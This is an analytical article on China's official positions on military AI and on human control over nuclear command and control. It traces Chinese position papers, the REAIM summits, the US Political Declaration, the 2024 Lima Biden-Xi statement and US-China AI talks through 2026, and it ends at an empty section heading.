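# China's official positions on military AI and human control over nuclear weapons

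## What China's position papers say about AI in weapons

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Since 2021, it has published a series of documents on how governments should regulate military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them deal with weapons in general, and they limit AI more in some parts of the nuclear forces than in others.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, advise its leaders, and order and carry out nuclear use. If a satellite detects a possible missile launch, for example, software classifies the heat signal as a missile, a space rocket or a fire on the ground (warning). Other software ranks the options, such as waiting for radar to confirm or firing back (advice). A leader chooses (decision), and crews carry out the order (execution). AI could be used at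 any of these four steps, and a rule about one need not cover the others. Even if only a leader may order a launch, that leader could be choosing from a list that software drew up, in response to an alarm that software raised, with only minutes to decide.

China also has a declared policy of no first use, which means it promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The policy does not settle how China would establish that another country had used them first, or whether machines may help to establish it. This matters most for launch on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before it lands, because a state that believes in no first use could launch on a false alarm and become the first user.

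The phrase "human control" appears throughout the Chinese documents. Broadly, it means that people, not machines, direct a weapon or take a decision, but governments disagree about how much this requires. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that some states want "meaningful human control", which implies constant, analytical decision making by a person. Others hold that the human role depends on the context, so it might sometimes be enough that somebody launched the weapon and can call it off.

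### The 2021 position paper

China set out its general position in Geneva in December 2021, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which countries discuss autonomous weapons. China's ambassador, Li Song, told the conference that countries, "especially great powers", should show restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. Li presented the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which has eight paragraphs of recommendations. Nearly all of them are about what "countries" need to do, and none makes a specific commitment about China's own forces.

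On strategic security, the paper's first topic, China says countries should "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and should keep military AI from deepening miscalculation, escalating conflicts or upsetting the strategic balance. The word "absolute" lets a state seek a large advantage while denying that it wants an absolute one. In the next paragraph, China explicitly accepts that countries will develop advanced weapons, and objects only to using military AI to start wars, pursue hegemony or undermine another country's sovereignty and territorial security. On law, China asks that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. On ethics, it asks countries to observe "national or regional" norms, so standards could vary from place to place.

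Under the heading of technological security, China says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. The requirement on suspension is weaker, since countries only have to make efforts towards it. China does not explain which systems are relevant.

Of the four steps, the sentence applies mainly to execution, because it refers to weapon systems. A computer that classifies satellite signals is not a weapon system in the ordinary sense, and neither is a program that ranks a leader's options. The sentence covers the decision step only by implication. Even at execution, it fits nuclear forces poorly. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, so a strict requirement that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time would rule out the missile itself, with or without AI, which China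 is very unlikely to have meant.

On research and development, China asks countries to treat humans as the "final subject of responsibility", to set up ways of holding people accountable and to train operators. This is a weaker demand than human control, because a court can hold a commander responsible for a target that a machine picked. The same paragraph of the paper calls for "necessary human-machine interaction" over a weapon's whole life cycle, but what counts as "necessary" depends on the combat environment and the weapon.

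China then recommends "tiered and categorized regulation", meaning different rules for different kinds and levels of risk, but it names no tiers. It adds that countries should avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences. This is the paper's best support for inferring a nuclear restriction, since few consequences are more serious than a mistaken launch, but the paper does not state one.

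The last paragraphs cover diplomacy and trade. China wants a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus, and wants rich countries to help poorer ones govern AI. It also opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and calls for the removal of man-made barriers in science and technology. These last two points seem to reflect China's dispute with the United States over access to advanced technology. Throughout these documents, China calls for restraint in using AI while also claiming a right to acquire it.

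The word "nuclear" does not appear in the paper. The closest it comes is to mention strategic balance and stability, terms diplomats commonly use about relations between nuclear powers. Much of the reason must be that China submitted the paper under a treaty on conventional weapons, so the omission is poor evidence that China wanted to exempt its nuclear forces. Still, the title covers military applications of AI in general, and China chose to open with strategic security, so it could have included a sentence on nuclear command.

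An early response, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), dismissed the paper as "gibberish" and said it did not mention restricting machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. That is overstated, because requiring human control over weapons is a restriction of some kind, but the article is right that the wording would stop very little. It also quotes the analyst Megha Pardhi, who thought that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible state and feared either that it could not catch up or that its own capabilities were not good enough. Her reading is plausible for 2021, but it is an inference about motive that the paper cannot confirm.

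### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

Eight months later, China submitted a more specific paper, *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has led the treaty's work on autonomous weapons since 2017. It proposes dividing these weapons into unacceptable ones, which would be prohibited, and acceptable ones, which would be regulated.

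China explains the distinction using what it calls the killing chain: observation, orientation, decision, action "and other critical links". It argues that a weapon that is autonomous at certain links will not necessarily have indiscriminate effects, so a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. This is a reasonable argument against banning all autonomy in weapons, because a drone that flies itself home raises different worries from one that picks out people to kill.

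The argument is weak, however, in how it treats observation. China cites reconnaissance drones as a case where autonomy lies outside the killing chain and so raises no humanitarian concern, but two paragraphs later it lists observation as the chain's first link. Autonomous observation can do great harm if somebody acts on a wrong reading, and a false missile alarm is the extreme case. The links in China's chain roughly correspond to warning, advice, decision and execution in NC3. China does not apply its reasoning to NC3, but if it did, the reasoning would allow machines to carry out the early steps without human control as long as people controlled the later ones.

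Under China's definition, an unacceptable system has at least five features, and China proposes banning systems that have all of them. The table applies the definition to two imagined cases. The first is a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) that a crew has sent to attack enemy radars, with no radio link to call it back. The second is a computer that fires nuclear missiles at preset targets whenever its sensors report an attack. The CCW does not deal with nuclear weapons, so the second case is included only to test the definition's wording.

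| Feature in China's definition | Loitering munition hunting radars | Automatic nuclear launch on warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: a sufficient lethal payload | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes, after launch | Yes |
| No termination: once started, nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes, once the missiles fly |
| Indiscriminate killing: it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for radars | No, it waits for an alarm and has set targets |
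| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed | No, its software is fixed |

The ban covers neither system. The second exclusion is startling because a machine that could start a nuclear war without anyone being consulted would not count as unacceptable.

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, calls the line "remarkably narrow" and argues that it leaves out a wide range of emerging systems, many of which China is developing. Mako is largely right about the prohibition. The fourth feature narrows it most, because a weapon that kills regardless of its target already breaks the law of war, so banning it would add little. As for the fifth, a military is unlikely to order a weapon that nobody can stop and that develops beyond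 its instructions. Many other governments have also moved towards a two-class scheme, but the version that Bruun and colleagues describe sets one condition for prohibition instead of China's five, banning any system that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law.

In China's defense, its model is the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before armies had fielded them, so a ban on something nobody has yet built is not necessarily pointless. China also invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. A weapon that falls outside the unacceptable class is not automatically acceptable. An acceptable system may be highly autonomous, but it must "always" be under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must follow the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionate force. The radar-hunting drone fails that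 test because nobody can suspend it, and the automatic launcher fails it too. Read literally, then, China's two classes leave out the systems that worry people most.

The working paper does not address weapons that fall in the gap. For acceptable systems, China would let each country decide on its own measures "based on their own national situation". Mako adds that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about how it reviews the legality of new weapons, so outsiders have no good way to check. Mako reads the Chinese approach as closer to supervision, where a person watches and can step in, than to approval of each attack. That reading fits the working paper, in which the most concrete element of human control is the power to suspend.

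### The Global AI Governance Initiative

In October 2023 China widened its focus from weapons to AI as a whole. Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Within a week China's UN ambassador had sent the text to the secretary-general for circulation to the General Assembly.

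The full text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has one sentence on military policy. It states that all countries, "especially major countries", should take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to researching, developing and applying AI in the military field. This repeats the 2021 paper almost word for word but omits that paper's more specific lines on absolute advantage, on suspending weapons and on humans as the final bearers of responsibility.

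The Initiative does mention human control two paragraphs later, in a different context. There, China asks "R&D entities" to make AI more explainable and predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This instruction is for AI developers and does not mention militaries. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes the Initiative as stressing human oversight in military applications, but this combines two sentences that are separate in the text.

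The 2021 requirement covered "relevant weapon systems", while the Initiative's covers AI in general. Read generously, it would include the software used for warning and advice, which the 2021 wording misses, and would apply to a developer building a classifier for missile launches. But it is a recommendation about good engineering, listed with data accuracy and traceability, and it does not describe what a commander may delegate. The Initiative also proposes testing AI according to levels of risk, which makes the 2021 idea of tiers slightly more specific, and it supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. It, too, does not mention nuclear weapons.

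### From 2025 to the 2026 review conference

China made its fullest recent statement on military AI in April 2025, after the UN asked governments for their views. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) proposes a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". Most of it repeats earlier positions that states should not seek absolute military advantage, weapons should stay under human control, humans should bear final responsibility, and management should be tiered. It omits the most concrete element of the 2021 paper, the ability to suspend a weapon at any time. China gives no sign that the omission reflects a change in policy, and the submission cites the 2021 paper with approval, so it would be rash to call this a retreat. China also now says more about the benefits of military AI and asks for risk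 measures that do not hinder innovation.

China's delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it supports negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". States should first agree on what these weapons are and what the rules would cover, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). China called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) the most appropriate forum. The CCW works by consensus, so any party, including China, can block a result.

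On 6 November 2025 the committee adopted a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument, with 156 in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, according to the Lieber Institute article. Three weeks later, in a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, China (2025) praised the treaty, referred back to its 2021 paper and asked for substantive progress "as soon as possible", but did not mention a binding instrument. It also issued a white paper on arms control as a whole that month. Bruun and colleagues report that in the expert group that year, China was among a few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most states wanted to delete it, partly because they feared it would create a loophole for systems that wound people or destroy objects.

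Mako saw no shift in early 2026 and expected none. There has been some movement since, although it is hard to say how much of it came from China. On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus, which means that China did not block it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, records the group's chair explaining that the agreed elements include a requirement of human control and judgment, to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and measures on responsibility and on reducing risk. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced last-minute deletions and changes. China welcomed the report, backed the "continuous development of rules" within the treaty and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for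 the next stage, a phrase that could cover either negotiations or further discussion.

At the review conference in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed during drafting that ran through the last night. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China.

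Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage, goes further and lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. If China did drop its condition about maturity, that would be its first real change of position on the subject since 2022. But the evidence is thin, because the same summary counts European and NATO states among the supporters and then names Britain, France and Germany among those that resisted being bound. "Willingness" may therefore have meant little more than not blocking a protocol, which China had been willing to do for years.

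## The REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration

The CCW deals with autonomous weapons, which are only part of military AI. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on the wider subject, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a non-binding document for governments to endorse. China endorsed the first but not the second or third. The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the first summit, and China has not endorsed that either.

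### The Hague, February 2023

About 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended the first summit, in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), the governments there agreed a joint "call to action". The 25-paragraph text is cautious (REAIM, 2023). Its endorsers admit that they cannot fully anticipate how AI will affect armed forces, invite one another to write national strategies, and promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". They warn against adopting AI before testing it properly, but also note that a military that adopts it late may fall behind.

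The Call to Action does not mention nuclear weapons. It refers to a risk of "unintended escalation", which could include nuclear escalation, but proposes nothing specific to prevent it. Its promise about responsibility, like the one in China's 2021 position paper, is weaker than a requirement for human control.

China endorsed the statement, as did the United States, France, Germany and Japan, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* counts more than 60. Reuters also reported that China recommended working through the UN, so Beijing already preferred that forum when it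 signed. China gave up little by signing, since the statement, as human rights experts pointed out at the time, was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones.

### The US Political Declaration

On the summit's second day, in February 2023, the United States released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. That version mentions nuclear weapons, but the one issued in November 2023 does not.

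In the February version, the United States proposed that states keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. No other country publicly signed it. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) traces similar language to the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review and notes that the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in a joint statement.

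By November the United States had found other endorsers and dropped the nuclear sentence. None of the ten measures in the final text, reproduced in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), refers to nuclear weapons. Depp explains that many signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. On this account, the objection came from states without nuclear weapons, and China played no part in it.

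The ten measures are mostly about good management. Endorsing states should review whether their military AI is lawful, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Steene, who helped to develop the declaration at the Pentagon, and Jenks stress that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support software and systems that combine intelligence data. The declaration can therefore apply to software used for nuclear warning and advice, which China's phrase "relevant weapon systems" does not obviously cover. However, it does not require a person to control that software. Training against automation bias would help an officer facing a false missile alarm, but under the declaration each government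 decides whether its nuclear forces need it.

When Vice President Kamala Harris announced the new version on 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed it. By March 2024 the total was 54, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The U.S. State Department (2023) listed Libya, Malawi and Singapore among the endorsers, as well as close allies such as Britain and Japan, but not China. The endorsing states hold their own meetings and can refine the measures or add to them, so a government that joined late would be accepting a text that Washington had drafted and mostly friendly governments had revised. That gave China a reason to stay out, whatever it thought of the measures.

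The declaration's standing in Washington is unclear. The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn it, but has shown little interest in agreements of this kind. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before, and in 2026 it declined to endorse the outcome of the third REAIM summit. Other states also seem to be paying the declaration less attention. The 2024 summit document named it as a relevant initiative, but the 2026 document does not mention it.

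### Seoul, September 2024

The sentence on nuclear weapons reappeared in the Blueprint for Action from the second summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that representatives of more than 90 states took part and that 61 states supported the Blueprint. China attended but did not endorse it.

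The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduces the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs. The fifth is mostly about keeping AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. It then asks states to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons, and treats this as particularly important. The United States had dropped almost exactly the same words ten months earlier. The drafters added that the sentence is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", probably to reassure governments like those that had objected in 2023.

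The sentence explicitly covers execution, one of the four steps. It also covers warning and advice, because a sensor reading and a list of options both inform a leader's decision. It only implies that a state's leaders will make the decision itself. The sentence still goes further than anything in China's position papers, which concentrate on weapons. But each government can judge for itself which actions are "critical", and an analyst who glances at a computer's alarm before passing it on is arguably "involved".

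The Blueprint that China declined to endorse does not ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons, so the headline of the best-known report of the refusal, AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), is wrong. The Blueprint is not legally binding, as the AFP article explained, and its sentence on nuclear weapons calls for human control without prohibiting AI at any step. Most of the document covers other subjects, including data, training, testing and help for developing countries, so a government could have declined to endorse it for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Around 30 of the states present did not endorse it. China still passed up a chance to support the broadest nuclear commitment that any of these summits has produced.

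China does not appear to have published a reason for not endorsing the document, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP. The general principles are unlikely to have been the problem, because most match China's own papers. For example, endorsers agree that humans remain responsible for what AI does, that work on responsible AI should not hamper innovation, and that security measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI.

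The Blueprint was, however, more specific than the Call to Action. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives called it "more action-oriented", and RSIS (2025) also considered it a step up. Its endorsers encourage legal reviews and exchanges of information, and commit to further talks on testing and verification. China may have disliked those details, the acknowledgement of the US declaration, or the sentence on nuclear weapons, which was taken from the stated policy of three Western powers. China's public statements do not make clear which of these it objected to.

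### A Coruña, February 2026

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document, Pathways to Action, had much less support. Of the 85 attending states, 35 had endorsed it when the summit closed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 in late February, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. That list includes three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) but not China or the United States.

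The Pathways contain much more practical advice than the earlier documents. They recommend audit trails, incident reports, legal reviews of new weapons and a designated official for military AI in each relevant ministry. They also suggest that states visit one another's facilities and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. They recommend that decision-support systems "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". That could apply to a program that ranks a leader's nuclear options, but the Pathways, like the Call to Action, never mention nuclear weapons.

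The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that grew out of the first summit, had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. RSIS finds the omission of language on such control unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This is a good explanation for rejecting a binding agreement, but a weaker one for leaving out even the non-binding sentence from Seoul, which the United States and Britain had endorsed 17 months earlier.

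Li Chijiang, a deputy head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, led China's delegation. According to the ministry's account of the speech, which appears in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li called for "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and repeated that relevant weapon systems should always remain under human control. Li also supported a role for the UN and standards based on broad consensus. Li added that China would keep applying AI to its armed forces, but would not enter an arms race and would be open about its policy. These remarks do not explain why China would not endorse the Pathways.

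Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, gave three reasons why China declined, although a newspaper article is not a government statement. Jin argued that phrases such as "responsible use" are vague, that the framework could entrench Western dominance, and that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop it. The first and third arguments are in tension, because a document too vague to matter could hardly hold China back. The third is the most revealing, since it suggests that China declined because it did not want to be constrained.

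The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which states want responsible limits but fear falling behind their adversaries. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even in a non-binding text. Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe.

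### The dispute over forums

China says the UN should write the rules by broad consensus, and that groups of like-minded countries should not write them for everyone else. This argument has some merit. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers of the Seoul summit did not invite it, so a country with one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals had no say in the summit's sentence on nuclear weapons. The US declaration also began as a list of American principles that other countries could accept or reject.

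China may prefer forums where it can block a result or where the result does not bind it. The CCW works by consensus, although China was not mainly responsible for the weak outcome of the November 2026 review conference. CNA (2026), a Singapore broadcaster, blames that outcome on opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. General Assembly resolutions pass by majority vote but are generally not binding.

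The choice between the UN and the summits is also less stark than China suggests. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. RSIS sees the resolutions as a way to bring ideas from the summits to more states. The 2025 resolution, 80/58, urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and sets up three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

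China voted for the resolution. It is not among the ten states that the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists as opposing or abstaining, and it took part in other votes at the same meeting. The opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) quotes the American delegation's worry about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". China seems not to have explained its vote, since Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation from China on this resolution.

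This vote counts against the idea that China simply obstructs work on military AI. It also weakens China's complaint that the United States wants to write the rules with only its allies. That complaint fairly described the Political Declaration in 2023, but by 2026 the United States was refusing to endorse even a text that many of its allies supported.

The vote on Resolution 80/58 is less useful for explaining why China stayed out of the later REAIM documents. A government that preferred the UN would support the resolution because it is a UN text, and a government that wanted to avoid specific commitments could support it because it commits states to very little. The table compares what each explanation would predict across a wider set of texts, including the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

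| Text | If China mainly prefers the UN | If China mainly avoids specific commitments | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | Refuse | Endorse | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Refuse | Refuse | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Refuse | Refuse | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Refuse | Refuse | Did not endorse |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI, 2025 | Support | Support | Voted in favour |
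| Resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Support | Abstain or oppose | Abstained |

The two explanations differ only in the first and last rows, and the critics' view fits both better. In 2023 China endorsed a vague document from outside the UN. In 2025 it abstained on a UN resolution that urged states to finish the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, even though the resolution left that work to the CCW, China's preferred forum. China also abstained on UN resolution 80/23, which made a more specific demand about AI in nuclear command.

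Two cases are too few to rule out that China's preference for the UN is sincere. China could reasonably have decided after 2023 that the summits had become too Western, particularly once their documents began to acknowledge the US declaration. The critics' view is also hard to reconcile with the Lima statement of November 2024. Two months after China declined to endorse the Blueprint, Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden, outside the UN, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

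## Human-control statements by Chinese and US leaders, 2024 to 2026

At Lima, Biden obtained a narrower commitment than the one Washington had been asking China for. The American model was a joint paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The three countries promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The first version of the US Political Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint both drew on this wording.

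Like the Blueprint's sentence, the promise covers warning, advice and execution but leaves the decision itself implicit, presumably because nobody doubted that a president or prime minister would make it. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the US State Department, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. This was a bigger request than it looked, because a promise about everything that informs a nuclear decision also covers radars, satellites and the software that processes their signals, and China publishes very little about any of these.

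On 14 May 2024, Chinese and US officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. They discussed technological risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. In November, Dawn reported that nuclear decisions had probably not come up. The two governments had briefly resumed talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan.

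### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They signed no joint text, so their statement on human control over nuclear weapons exists only in the accounts that each government published. China published a readout in Chinese through the state news agency Xinhua and a longer overview from its foreign ministry.

| Account | On nuclear weapons | On military AI in general |
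|---|---|---|
| White House readout | Both presidents affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) | The same words | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Xinhua readout in Chinese, by Han Mo and Yang Yijun | Humans should continue to control the decision | Nothing |

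The nuclear wording in the two English texts is identical, which suggests that officials had agreed on it beforehand. The line on military AI is nearly identical too, and it resembles China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which a year earlier had called for countries to take "a prudent and responsible attitude". China seems to have proposed this line and the United States the nuclear one, with each accepting the other's.

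The Xinhua version gives the nuclear point little prominence, placing it at the end of a long sentence about AI governance, after the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions. The Chinese wording is slightly ambiguous. It could mean either that humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries keep to a decision that humans control nuclear use. The ministry's English version has the first meaning.

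Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before. The United States had already said as much with its allies, so the statement was new for China, and The Public's Radio (2024) and the US Institute of Peace (USIP) both called it a first for China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered it the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise resembled the previous year's.

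According to the White House transcript, Sullivan wanted agreement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons because of a longer-term risk, not because he thought anyone was about to hand the weapons to AI. He worried that two countries strong in both AI and nuclear weapons would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere", he said, and human control was a straightforward place to begin.

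A reporter asked whether China had changed its position since declining to endorse the Seoul Blueprint. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but said that Biden and Xi had no such agreement when they met at Woodside, California, in 2023, that they had one now, and that reporters could draw their own conclusions.

### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence covers only the decision, one of the four steps. It omits the 2022 wording about informing and executing decisions, so it does not clearly require people to check a warning, question a computer's advice or carry out the order.

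A US case that CNN reported in September 2026 shows why warning matters, although it did not involve nuclear weapons. According to CCTV News's summary of the CNN story, US forces were preparing to board a merchant ship that an intelligence report described as carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer rechecked the report and found that AI had helped to produce it. The analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. People controlled the decision to board throughout, but they still nearly made a mistake. The officer prevented it by rechecking the warning, a step that the Lima sentence does not require.

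One could also read "human control over the decision" as requiring some human control over the information behind it. A leader who has only a few minutes to decide, and who gets every fact from software that nobody has checked, may have little real control. A negotiator could reasonably argue this, but neither government has said that it reads the words this way.

The statement also leaves open when a person must decide. In a crisis, a leader could switch on the automatic launcher imagined earlier, which fires whenever its sensors report an attack. Because the leader chose to switch it on, the leader could claim that a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, although nobody would judge the alarm that triggered the launch. To exclude this, the statement would have to require a person to decide at the time, about a particular attack.

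Neither government defined "human control" or proposed a way to verify it. Verification would be very hard because satellite images can show missile silos but not which program an officer is consulting inside a command post. An officer who approves everything the computer suggests also looks much like one who thinks each case through. Inspectors would need access to some of either state's most secret systems.

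The word "maintain" implies that both countries already have human control, so neither had to change anything. Sullivan called the sentence an agreement, but in the published versions the leaders only affirm the need to maintain that control.

### From Lima to the White House

Sullivan said he had no assurances that Donald Trump, then president-elect, would honour the statement. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed there that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as China confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

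On his return visit, Xi said publicly at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). China's account of the closed talks, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), repeats the point and adds that the two sides should jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

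Xi was talking about AI in general, although his words resemble the Lima sentence. CCTV News' *独家视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026) reported that he had used the same wording in July at an AI conference in Shanghai, where he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency response. The wording goes back to the instruction to developers in the 2023 Initiative. It is broader than the Lima sentence but much less specific, and mentions neither weapons nor any decision that a person must make.

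Trump was less enthusiastic in public. Hours before the talks, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China felt the same, and wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. Two days earlier, he had told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

The visit still produced agreements on AI and crisis communication. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Washington calls the talks the "Super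 Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on the new term, though China's own text uses "AI".

Opinions of these arrangements varied. Before the summit, Asia Times quoted Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist who expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful and told the Associated Press that working-level and military channels could make stability between the two countries more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). CCTV compared the incident channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two capitals communicated. It also quoted Kevin Rudd, the former Australian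 prime minister, as saying he understood that the new channel was already working.

The hotline is a useful comparison because it gave leaders a way to question an alarm without limiting any weapons. An AI incident channel could serve a similar purpose if, for example, one side's software broke into the other's military network. But China's list does not define an incident or mention military systems, so it is unclear whether officials could use the channel in such a case. The planned military memorandum may matter more for nuclear risk, although it is not specifically about AI.

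The same list commits both countries to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains this as a relationship in which cooperation comes first and competition stays within limits. It is not a nuclear commitment, although in arms control "strategic stability" usually means that neither side has a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons.

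### The Shenzhen meeting

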